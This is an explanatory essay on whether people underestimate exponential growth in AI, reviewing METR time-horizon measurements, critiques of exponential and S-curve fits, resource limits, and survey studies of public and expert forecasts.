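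The advice had no statistically significant effect on approval of closing restaurants, compulsory masks or part-time remote teaching. If it had no effect on any of the four measures, and the measures were independent, there would still be an almost one in five chance of at least one result being statistically significant at the usual threshold. Jäckle and Ettensperger also found signs that 10 to 15 percent of participants in the American study had answered carelessly, which would have pushed the estimates up.

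The best available estimate of the change in opinion is therefore less than one point out of ten, on one measure in a small sample. Neither team reports a follow-up, so it is unclear how long the effect lasted.

### What if the growth does not continue?

Most of these tasks tell participants the growth rule. The students knew that cases would double every three days, so any low estimate was wrong. With AI, however, forecasters disagree about whether the doubling will continue. Schonger and Sele write that to overcome the bias, people must first recognise that a process is exponential and then override their intuition about it. The remedies help mainly with the second step.

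A remedy that makes people extrapolate more steeply improves their forecasts only if the trend holds. In the German experiment, the advice led to an answer of 1.6 million infections by 9 April, which is five doublings from 50,000. Johns Hopkins University had counted fewer than half a million in the United States by that date, because growth had slowed. Someone who had added 25,000 every three days would have predicted 175,000, which is also wrong, but by a smaller factor.

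Asking for dates is somewhat safer when the growth rate is uncertain. If one person expects a measure of AI capability to double every four months and another expects it to double every seven, they will predict very different levels for three years from now. Asked instead when the measure will reach 32 times its present level, one will say 20 months and the other 35. The disagreement is then easier to understand and plan for, but both dates are wrong if progress levels off before the measure reaches that level.

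## Is AI progress exponential?

The most widely cited measure of AI progress, the length of software task that the best models can complete, has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, and faster since 2024. But another measure of the same models rises in a nearly straight line, and AI agents do much worse in real work than on tests. No one can tell from the data where the growth will level off.

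### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known figures are time horizons from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests what AI models can do. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent, where length is the time a skilled human needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure to express test results in terms of human work. Unlike a percentage score, a time horizon has no upper limit, so it can keep growing exponentially if capability does.

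METR first times people on the tasks. The suite it adopted in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. About four professionals typically attempt each one, according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. For 29 percent of the tasks, it has no valid times and relies on an expert's estimate.

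METR then runs each model several times on every task, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a falling curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the time a human needs. A more capable model has a higher α, while β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50 percent chance the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β). If α is 6 and β is 1, with t in minutes, the horizon is 64 minutes. The same model would succeed on about 73 percent of tasks half as long and 27 percent of tasks twice as long.

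The horizon describes the difficulty of a task, and AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model with a two-hour horizon can't do every two-hour task. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from skilled people who are new to the project, so someone who already knew the code would often be faster.

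### How fast has the horizon doubled?

The doubling time depends heavily on the starting year. The table shows the figure from the 2025 paper and two that METR (2026) calculated in January 2026 with its larger set of tasks.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 (2025 paper) | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| Since 2023 (January 2026) | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 (January 2026) | 89 days | 17-fold |

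The last two rows cover overlapping periods, but over two years their doubling times give very different increases, 48-fold and almost 300-fold. The shortest doubling time is also based on the fewest models. Later estimates are closer to four months. The writer Dror Poleg, using METR's results up to April 2026, gives a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also gives four months.

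These doubling times are more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. If those times were wrong by as much as people typically differ, every horizon could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, because multiplying all the horizons by the same factor shifts the line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, it would have underestimated how long those tasks take, and the true growth would be faster than measured. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

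### A straight line or an exponential?

In METR's January 2026 table, GPT-4, from March 2023, has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, has one of 60 minutes. Someone who knew only these two values could have made very different forecasts for November 2025, nine months later, depending on the curve they chose.

The horizon had grown by 56.5 minutes in 713 days, or about 29 minutes a year. Extending that straight line gives 82 minutes. The same growth is also a 17-fold increase, or a doubling every 174 days, and extending that exponential gives 178 minutes. METR measured 320 minutes (with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes) for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released that month.

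The straight line's prediction was therefore too low by a factor of almost four, and even the bottom of the interval is more than twice that prediction. The exponential was too low by a factor of 1.8 but falls just inside the interval, so this one result does not show that growth had sped up. METR later corrected a mistake in its calculations, which lowered recent values by up to 20 percent. Even a 20 percent cut would leave Opus 4.5 at 256 minutes.

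### The tests became too easy

METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't in order to fix the upper end of the curve. By early 2026 it was running out of tasks that were hard enough. It estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, twice that of the previous leader, but Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The apparent acceleration could have been real or due to noise. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

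On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which describes those capabilities as both improving and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse where the work required judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, for instance, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

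### Exponential on which scale?

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By its figures, the best score has grown roughly linearly since 2024, by 14 to 15 points a year, while METR's horizon kept doubling.

The two findings are compatible. With a doubling time of 131 days, the horizon doubles about 2.8 times a year. If the index rises by 14 or 15 points over that year, each doubling adds about 5 points, so moving from one hour to two adds as much as moving from eight hours to sixteen. METR's formula contains the same relationship. If β is the same for all models, each doubling of the horizon adds β to α. The same test results therefore look linear when plotted as α and exponential when plotted in minutes.

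Both would also predict the same date for a model that can do a month-long task if each extended their own straight line (on a logarithmic scale, in the case of minutes). The disagreement that matters in practice is about which pattern of growth will continue. In the example above, assuming that the horizon would keep multiplying by a constant factor worked better than assuming it would keep gaining a constant number of minutes.

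It is harder to say how much better a model with twice the horizon is. Tests can show that one model is better than another, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure can show by how much, because none has units that always stand for the same improvement, as a degree Celsius always stands for the same difference in temperature.

Nguyen and Fithian found direct evidence of this problem in METR's data. They allowed the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI to bend instead of assuming a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Difficulty hardly increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute the exponential pattern. Their result suggests that recent progress was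 more impressive than it looks on METR's chart, since the best models passed 30 minutes around the end of 2024 and the doublings after that came faster despite being harder.

### Inputs, test results and real work

Companies can increase their inputs to AI exponentially without getting exponential results. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power used in training has grown 4.5-fold a year, while scores on the Epoch index have risen by a constant number of points a year. If each further step on the index requires multiplying the inputs again, a company that added the same amount of computing power every year would see its progress slow.

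Recent results from inside Anthropic point to faster growth. METR studied the company's internal data between August and October 2026, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's index of test results had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If this index relates to the horizon as Epoch's does, the horizon's doubling time has shortened. METR attributes most of the change to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. But the index covers tasks that are easy to check, progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, and Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most useful. The result also depends on models that the public cannot use. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*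 that the released models alone could be read as a single jump at Mythos with no other change of pace.

AI succeeds much less often in everyday work than on tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. It also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

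Applying METR's formula to these four success rates, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges, gives a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. Both are far below the 16 hours or more found in METR's tests. But the horizon doubled about every five months, which is not much slower than in METR's tests.

Progress looks slower at a higher standard of reliability. The technologist Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. The same rough calculation supports this. It gives an 80 percent horizon of 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, although it extends the curve well beyond the tasks in OpenAI's figures. Agents seem to have become much better at sometimes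 completing long tasks and only slightly better at completing short ones reliably. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

A plausible explanation for the gap between tests and work is that METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, involve no other people or agents, and rarely penalize mistakes. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* concludes that the measure shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, both for these reasons and because the people who supplied the human times were few and unrepresentative. OpenAI's figures suggest that this goes too far. The tests greatly overstated the length of task that agents could handle at the company, but they correctly indicated that this length was growing quickly.

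### Has the turning point already passed?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) most directly challenge the claim of exponential growth in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, which they presented at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference, as *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. They fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's turning point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. They interpret this to mean that the horizon had by then stopped growing exponentially and was rising in a nearly straight line.

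Ge and colleagues' S-curve typically misses METR's values by about 5 minutes, while METR's exponential misses them by about 18. But this comparison favours the S-curve, because Ge and colleagues measured the errors in minutes and squared them. A curve that gives GPT-4 a horizon of 10 minutes instead of 3.5 is wrong by a factor of almost three, but adds only 42 to the total. Missing GPT-5's 137 minutes by 20 percent adds about 750. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on a handful of models from 2025 and very little on the six years of growth before them. METR fits its line to logarithms, so a 20 percent error counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable and that they tested their curve only on the data they had fitted it to.

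Models released since then show that the simple S-curve, with its turning point in June 2025, has failed as a forecast. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the turning point. The fitted curve passes close to GPT-5's 137 minutes in August 2025 and was lower in June, so its ceiling cannot be much above four and a half hours. METR's newer set of tasks gives GPT-5 a horizon of 214 minutes, which would raise the ceiling to about seven hours. METR's best estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was 12 hours, although the low end of the interval was 5, and Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16.

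Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model that is harder to dismiss. It treats an AI model's capability as the product of two S-curves. One describes the base model, which learns from large amounts of text. The other describes reasoning, the ability to work through a problem in steps, which companies began to train explicitly with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. In the fitted version, the base-model curve passes its turning point in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026. In this model, growth looks exponential only as long as new breakthroughs take off when older technologies level off.

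The paper supports this with a proof that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first and eventually levels off. In the proof, growth also slows each time a component levels off, but METR measured faster growth after 2024. The fitted model can allow for this faster growth because it includes reasoning only from the first models that had it. Another new component could prolong the growth in the same way, and the model cannot predict whether one will arrive.

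OpenAI has published how well its base models predict text that was not in their training data. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that this measure hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits the claim that base models had levelled off. It then improved greatly from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of this curve is an artefact of the measurement. If the shape is real, base models paused and then resumed improving, which a single S-curve does not allow.

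### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

METR does not reply to Ge and colleagues by name, but its explanation of its method rejects S-curves for two reasons. METR has seen no slowdown in the growth of the horizon, and small changes in the early data lead to very different estimated ceilings. Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour, and the horizon is doubling every four months. The table shows how the horizon would grow over three years with no ceiling, a ceiling of 1,000 hours, and a ceiling of 100 hours.

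| Years from the start | No ceiling | Ceiling at 1,000 hours | Ceiling at 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 1 | 8 hours | 7.9 hours | 7.5 hours |
| 2 | 64 hours | 60 hours | 39 hours |
| 3 | 512 hours | 339 hours | 84 hours |

After one year, the highest and lowest values in the three futures differ by about 7 percent. That gap is too small to detect with measurements as imprecise as METR's for Claude Opus 4.6, which had an interval of 5 to 66 hours at a similar level. By the third year the values differ by a factor of six, but by then a forecast of the slowdown would no longer be much use.

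The lack of a slowdown so far is weak evidence for confident exponential forecasts. To estimate the ceiling on AI progress, forecasters need information beyond the past trend, such as how much more electricity, data and money developers can obtain.

### Power, data and money

Suppose the largest training run draws 100 megawatts, computing power keeps growing 4.5-fold a year, and each year's chips do 1.4 times as much work per unit of electricity as the previous year's. The largest run would then need about 1 gigawatt after two years and 34 gigawatts after five, roughly Britain's average electricity use. Better chips or longer training runs would delay this rise in demand, but at this pace a tenfold increase in available power would allow only about two more years of growth.

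The same arithmetic applies to money. If a training run costs 1 billion dollars and the cost triples every year, it reaches 243 billion after five years. Investors will pay for that only if they expect revenue to grow in proportion. So far they have been willing, and Anthropic's stock market listing in autumn 2026 was a great success. Ge and colleagues say base models levelled off because of the cost of scaling, but OpenAI's later results suggest that the cost was not a permanent barrier.

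More computing power helps in training mainly if there is also more data to learn from, and people do not write good text at an exponentially growing rate. Companies have partly avoided this limit with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and learns from whether it succeeds. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and less well on tasks where success is hard to define or slow to confirm, such as choosing a research direction. Progress could therefore continue on the kinds of task METR can most easily measure while slowing on others.

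Comparison with the human brain suggests that AI could learn better than current methods allow. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, estimates that a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations by the age of 30. The largest AI training runs passed that figure about two years before the paper was published, yet people learn from far less text. Erdil infers that AI falls short of people in many fields because its learning algorithms are worse, and that better ones must be possible. The comparison doesn't show how long researchers will need to find them.

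Infobae reports that METR, in its study of Anthropic, found no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would greatly slow AI progress over the next 12 months, but that it changed its mind several times during the study and was not confident in this conclusion.

Reaching a limit would not necessarily stop the growth either. Suppose the horizon depended only on computing power, and companies could no longer increase their spending or electricity use. If better chips still raised computing power 1.4-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold, the horizon's doubling time would lengthen from 131 days to about 19 months. The horizon would still grow exponentially, but the next two doublings would take more than three years instead of about nine months.

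## Does the public underestimate AI progress, and is this bias the cause?

In 2017 many Americans did not know what AI could already do, yet they expected human-level AI slightly sooner than experts had. It is not clear that exponential growth bias contributed much to either. The most direct research on the question is *Unaware or Unaccepting* (Meikle, 2018), a business dissertation from the University of Utah. Meikle argues that this bias makes people underestimate AI and that motivated reasoning makes them reject its unwelcome consequences. He tested these ideas in six studies with Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks.

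### What Americans knew and expected in 2017

In Study 1, run in September 2017, Meikle gave 213 people a list of 12 tasks. He asked in what year computers or robots had first done each one, or would be able to, and people could also answer "never". By his account, machines had already done four of the tasks and arguably another four.

| Task | Year achieved | Median answer | Answered "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
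| Beat a human at matching images | 2015 | 2020 | 10% |
| Identify types of cancer in patients | 2016 | 2030 | 15% |
| Beat a professional at poker | 2017 | 2020 | 7% |
| Scan legal documents for errors | 2017 | 2020 | 5% |
| Translate as well as a human | arguable | 2025 | 15% |
| Write programs comparable to human ones | arguable | 2030 | 15% |
| Write news articles that pass as human | arguable | 2030 | 29% |
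| Produce music that passes as human | arguable | 2030 | 30% |

Machines had clearly not done the last four tasks: hosting a game show, organising a fundraiser, writing a blockbuster screenplay and founding a religion. More than half the participants thought machines would never do the last two.

Most participants therefore expected events that had already happened, but they may simply have missed the news. The program Libratus had beaten four poker professionals earlier that year, and someone who hadn't heard about it could get the date wrong without misjudging any growth rate. The typical error was also small for three of the four completed tasks, since 2020 was the nearest round year. The date for cancer is debatable too. Meikle's main example is a television report comparing the treatments IBM's Watson suggested with those doctors had chosen, and choosing a treatment is a different task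 from identifying a type of cancer.

Study 2 went against Meikle's hypothesis. He asked 388 people either when AI would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, or when a computer would pass a one-hour Turing test, and compared their answers with older expert surveys. A computer passes the test if a human questioner can't tell from typed answers whether a machine is replying. The public's median date for a 50 percent chance of human-level AI was 2040, while the experts' was 2045. For a 90 percent chance, the public's date was 2055 and the experts' was 2075. The public also expected a 50 percent chance of a computer passing the Turing test by 2030, ten years before the experts.

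These comparisons are rough. The experts answered between 2009 and 2013, and only 21 of them answered the question about the Turing test. For human-level AI, Meikle used the survey in Bostrom and Müller (2014), *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, to which 170 of 550 experts replied. Bostrom and Müller worried that people who thought human-level AI was unlikely, or a confused idea, had ignored the survey. They pressed 28 non-respondents by personal email but got only three more answers, too few to settle the matter. If sceptics were missing, experts as a whole expected human-level AI even later, and the public's forecasts were earlier than theirs by a wider margin than Meikle found.

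Respondents to another American survey, the pilot study for GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, also expected human-level AI sooner than AI experts did. The median respondent gave it a 44 percent chance of arriving by 2027 and a 62 percent chance by 2037, which implies an even chance by around 2030.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that exponential growth bias dominates the public's view of AI. Someone who underestimates both what today's machines can do and how fast they will improve should predict a later date than an expert does. But this test is weak, because misjudging growth distorts estimates of dates much less than estimates of quantities, as in the Swiss epidemic experiment.

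The public sometimes expects slower progress than experts do. In a pilot study, Meikle asked 100 people when self-driving cars would drive 90 percent of the miles in the United States, and their median answer was 2055. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, told Meikle it probably wouldn't happen until 2025 or 2030, and called himself more pessimistic than most experts. It had not happened by the end of 2025.

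### Compound growth and unwelcome futures

Study 3 did not mention AI. Meikle asked 455 people to guess, without calculating, what one dollar in a bank would become after 20 and 40 years at one of six growth rates between 10 and 500 percent a year. At 10 percent growth, 61 percent of participants guessed too low for year 20 and 79 percent guessed too low for year 40. At 50 percent growth, every participant guessed too low for year 40. The correct answer was about 11 million dollars, and the median guess was about 135 dollars.

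Meikle concluded that people become less accurate as growth gets faster and the period gets longer. He measured their errors in dollars, which exaggerates the pattern because the same percentage error is more dollars when the correct answer is larger. But the pattern remains when errors are measured as a percentage of the correct answer. At 10 percent growth, the median error was 55 percent after 20 years and 73 percent after 40.

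In Study 4, 802 people chose how intelligent computers were compared with either humans or chimpanzees, and by what percentage computers improved each year. Meikle then calculated what their answers implied. Someone who thought humans were 1,000 times more intelligent than computers, and that computers improved by 50 percent a year, was told that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans in 50 years. Participants rated how much they agreed with the result from 1 to 7.

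Average agreement was 4.29 when computers were compared with humans and 4.54 when they were compared with chimpanzees. Among the 318 people who had chosen growth of at least 50 percent, the averages were 4.31 and 4.89. Meikle interprets the gap as motivated reasoning, since people presumably mind less if computers overtake chimpanzees. However, the gap is small, and both averages are slightly on the side of agreement, so "reject" is too strong a word. The two groups may also have chosen different starting points and so judged different numbers.

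Participants could also reasonably disagree with the result. Meikle asked how fast computers improve each year, and someone who answers 50 percent may not believe that this rate will continue for half a century. But such doubts would lower agreement in both groups, so they do not explain the gap between them.

Study 5 tested the same idea more simply. Meikle showed 639 people four predictions, such as that by 2060 machines would be able to do most tasks humans can do today. One group saw only the predictions. For a second group he added a pleasant consequence, such as the freedom to pursue one's passions, and for a third an unpleasant one, such as mass unemployment. Average agreement was 4.16 with no consequence and 4.15 with a pleasant one, but only 3.66 with an unpleasant one. Some participants may have accepted the prediction about machines but doubted that mass unemployment would follow,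 and Meikle's single rating can't separate doubts about the prediction from doubts about the consequence.

Study 6 was meant to combine the two biases. Meikle told 909 people that machines would affect 50,000 of America's 125 million jobs by 2018, and that this number would grow by 50,000, 10 percent or 50 percent a year. He then asked whether machines would have taken over essentially all jobs, with widespread poverty, by 4516, 2101 or 2055, depending on the growth rate. Half the participants instead read that machines would help people with all those jobs and create abundance.

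People agreed more with the pleasant future (4.09) than with the unpleasant one (3.48). They also agreed slightly less when growth was fast (3.63) than when it was slow (3.99), but this proves little, because someone can reasonably doubt that something will happen by 2055 and still think it possible by 4516. Meikle predicted that exponential growth bias would be worse for unpleasant outcomes, but the study did not find this interaction. He suggests the sample may have been too small.

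Study 6 also has an arithmetic problem. At 50 percent growth a year, 50,000 jobs become 125 million by 2038, so participants in the fast-growth group judged a date about 17 years later than the one their information implied.

### The missing link

These studies show that people didn't know some of what AI could do in 2017, that they underestimate compound growth, and that they agree less with unwelcome predictions. They do not show that a person's error on compounding predicts their error about AI. Different people took part in Studies 1 and 3, and Meikle connects the two results only by argument. Study 4 comes closest, because participants chose their own growth rate for AI. But Meikle then did the compounding for them, which removed the step that exponential growth bias would have affected.

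Researchers could test this directly by asking the same people how fast they think AI is improving, how capable they expect it to be in ten years, and what a sum of money will grow to at a stated interest rate. If the bias matters, those who do worst on the money question should also give AI forecasts that fall furthest below what the growth rate they gave implies. They could also teach half the participants to double step by step, as in the COVID-19 experiments, and see whether their AI forecasts rise. There does not seem to be a published study of either kind.

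In 2024, Meikle and Bryan Bonner of the University of Utah published two experiments on the topic in *Unaware and Unaccepting*. The University of Kansas, where Meikle now teaches, announced them under the headline *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds*. According to the announcement, people rejected unwelcome implications even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves, which is the result of Study 4. But one of the questions it quotes, about how people feel about a future in which AI equals human intelligence, is not in any of the six studies, so *Unaware and Unaccepting* seems to use at least some new material.

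The announcement also contains an error that illustrates how hard exponential growth is to judge. It quotes Meikle as saying that a penny doubled 64 times becomes more than 184 billion dollars. The correct figure is about 184 quadrillion dollars, a million times as much.

### Judging AI by what is hard for people

People can misjudge AI for reasons unrelated to how they think about growth. They learn about ability mostly by observing other people, and someone who can solve a hard mathematics problem can almost always solve an easy one. This pattern often doesn't hold for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, mention that ChatGPT passed an MBA exam but failed to count the letter "r" in "strawberry". They call the habit of applying human standards of difficulty to AI "human projection".

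To test for it, they gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5, an early model. ChatGPT got 82 percent right and people got 67 percent, but ChatGPT did about as well on the problems people found hard as on those they found easy. Other participants then predicted how ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person would do on a given problem, and earned money for accuracy. Those who judged ChatGPT expected it to do worse on problems that were harder for people, although the effect was about half as strong as for those who judged a person. Participants also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after seeing it fail an easy problem than after seeing it fail a hard one.

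Dreyfuss and Raux found the same reaction outside the laboratory, with a chatbot called Dewey that gives parenting advice. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, but they showed about 900 current or expecting parents real conversations in which it had misunderstood the question. All the answers shown were equally useless, but some were mistakes a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when the parent had asked which brand to buy. Others were mistakes a person would hardly make, such as recommending a brand of baby food. Of the parents who saw the more understandable mistakes, 49 percent later chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39 percent of those who saw the stranger ones.

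People may also underestimate AI because one absurd mistake can persuade them that a system is useless, even if it does difficult work well. They may then be surprised by what it can do without ever having tried to extrapolate its progress.

### Too much faith in impressive examples

Human projection can also make people overestimate AI. When a system does something that only a very capable person could do, people expect it to do easier things too. In another experiment, participants repeatedly assigned mathematics problems to a person or an AI and saw whether each choice succeeded. The person solved 78 percent of the easy problems and 23 percent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 percent of both. The best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems, but after 60 rounds, 34 percent of the participants chose it for everything.

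In that case, the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a person. When Dreyfuss and Raux presented the same AI as a "black box", only 15 percent made this mistake. In their theoretical model, projection first delays the adoption of an improving technology and then leads people to use it even for tasks that humans do better. The public could therefore be too sceptical about AI in one year and too enthusiastic a few years later.

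Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, review other biases that could work in either direction. People give more weight to examples that come to mind easily, so a film about killer robots or a headline about an AI detecting disease may affect their judgement more than a statistic. They also come to believe claims they hear often, whether these are warnings of catastrophe or a company's assurance that its product is safe. A single famous success may lead them to overlook how often similar projects fail. The paper is a literature review without new data, and Roy-Stang and Davies propose experiments to test whether these biases affect views of AI as they expect.

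Meikle's participants may have expected human-level AI so early partly because they had heard of impressive demonstrations. By 2017 computers had beaten champions at Go, poker and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and people who knew this may have assumed that computers would soon match other human abilities. Meikle did not ask what examples they had in mind.

### The argument from inside the field

The best-known recent case that people misunderstand exponential progress in AI is *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, a September 2025 essay by Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic. He compared people who see AI make mistakes and conclude that it will never work at a human level to people who saw few COVID-19 cases in early 2020 and dismissed the danger. He extended METR's time horizon trend to predict that AI models would be able to work on their own for an eight-hour day by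 the middle of 2026. In a podcast interview that year, quoted by the consultancy Global Advisors, he said that the length of task a model could do alone was doubling every three to four months.

METR's tests had confirmed the forecast by February 2026, but OpenAI's agents still failed at most research tasks that take four to eight hours in October.

Schrittwieser's success doesn't show that his critics had exponential growth bias. Someone who dismisses the technology after seeing a chatbot make a silly mistake may not be thinking about growth at all. Their reaction looks more like what Dreyfuss and Raux found.

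*Empiricists vs Extrapolators*, by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, applies the diagnosis even more broadly. It attributes repeated underestimates of AI progress to "exponential blindness", and its example is the S-curve forecast by Ge and colleagues, which later models exceeded. But Ge and colleagues doubted that the growth would continue, which is a different mistake from underestimating where continued growth leads.

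Read observes in *A.I.'s pandemic moment* that the comparison with COVID-19 has become very popular among AI enthusiasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* defends extrapolation against people who predict that growth is about to level off, but it also helps explain a weakness in this comparison. The best way to know how long a trend will last is to understand the process that produces it. Epidemiologists can estimate how fast a virus spreads and how many people it can still infect. Nobody has an equally well-tested account of why AI time horizons double, so doubting in 2025 that they would keep doubling was more justified than ignoring an epidemic.

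### Do people worry more if AI is coming sooner?

Even people who understand where AI is heading may prefer not to believe it. A Gallup poll that Meikle cites found that most Americans expected AI to improve lives and eliminate jobs, but not their own jobs. This looks like wishful thinking, but many of them could be right, because if AI eliminated a fifth of all jobs, four out of five workers would keep theirs.

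*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) surveyed 1,026 people in Sweden about the likelihood and timing of six developments: medical breakthroughs, higher living standards, mass unemployment, damage to democracy, AGI, and superintelligent AI that nobody can control. Of the respondents, 82.6 percent expected medical breakthroughs. People may accept this prediction easily because it is welcome, or because they have already heard about AI that helps doctors.

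In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested more directly how people react to a short timeline. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in a wide range of professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth read no forecast. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, said how worried they were, and rated policies such as retraining, limits on automation and a universal basic income.

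An earlier date generally did not make people more concerned about losing jobs, and it did not increase their support for any of these policies. Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast were more concerned about unemployment than the group that read none, but did not differ from it in the policies they favoured. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), of the individual forecasts, only the one for 2060 significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that people found it more credible than a warning of imminent disruption.

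Reading the forecasts also hardly changed participants' own estimates of when job losses would come. Most people who read that AI would replace workers by 2026 apparently did not believe it, so the experiment does not show how they would react if they did. Motivated reasoning would produce this result, but so would ordinary scepticism about a forecast that AI would replace engineers, teachers and nurses in less than three years. In the COVID-19 experiments, by contrast, participants worked out the higher numbers themselves, and their support for some restrictions rose. Nobody seems to have tried the same approach with AI, by having people calculate what their own estimate of its progress implies and then asking them what governments should do.

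## Have expert forecasts of AI been too slow or too fast?

Since 2021, AI models have usually scored higher on tests than experts expected, and by the end of 2025 the leading AI companies were earning about twice what a well-informed group of forecasters had predicted. Self-driving taxis, however, came years later than promised. Forecasts of human-level AI have changed a lot, but nobody can yet say whether they were too slow or too fast.

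### Five percent in twenty years

An older dispute shows how much a forecast depends on the way the forecaster extends a trend. Between 2012 and 2017, the economist Robin Hanson asked AI researchers he knew how far their own subfield had come towards human-level performance in the past 20 years. They typically said 5 to 10 percent, and fewer than half thought progress was speeding up. Hanson extended these answers in a straight line, so that covering the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

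His critics point out that the computing power available for AI research grew about 1,000-fold in those 20 years, so anyone who assumes that later decades will resemble that period must also assume the same growth in computing power. Hanson's answers implied an overall wait of 372 years. If the price of computation keeps falling tenfold every 7.7 years and budgets grow with the world economy, at 3.5 percent a year, the largest training run at the end of that wait would use about 10⁵³ times as much computation as in 2020, which is vastly more than evolution needed to produce human intelligence.

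If human-level AI can't require that much, the researchers' percentages don't represent equal amounts of time. One dollar growing at 10 percent a year takes 217 years to become a billion dollars, but only 24 more to become ten billion. Someone who had a tenth of the ten billion in year 217 and assumed linear growth would expect to wait almost 2,000 more years for the rest.

A larger survey in 2016 by AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, fits this second reading better. Of the researchers who answered, 67 percent said progress was accelerating, and a straight line through their answers gave 36 years instead of 372. But the answers of those who had spent at least 20 years in their subfield gave 142 years.

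The critics assume that computing power is the main limit on AI progress. If human-level AI also needs an idea that nobody has had, more computing power may not be enough. Their argument also only rules out a very late date. To predict an earlier date, a forecaster has to estimate how much computation human-level AI requires.

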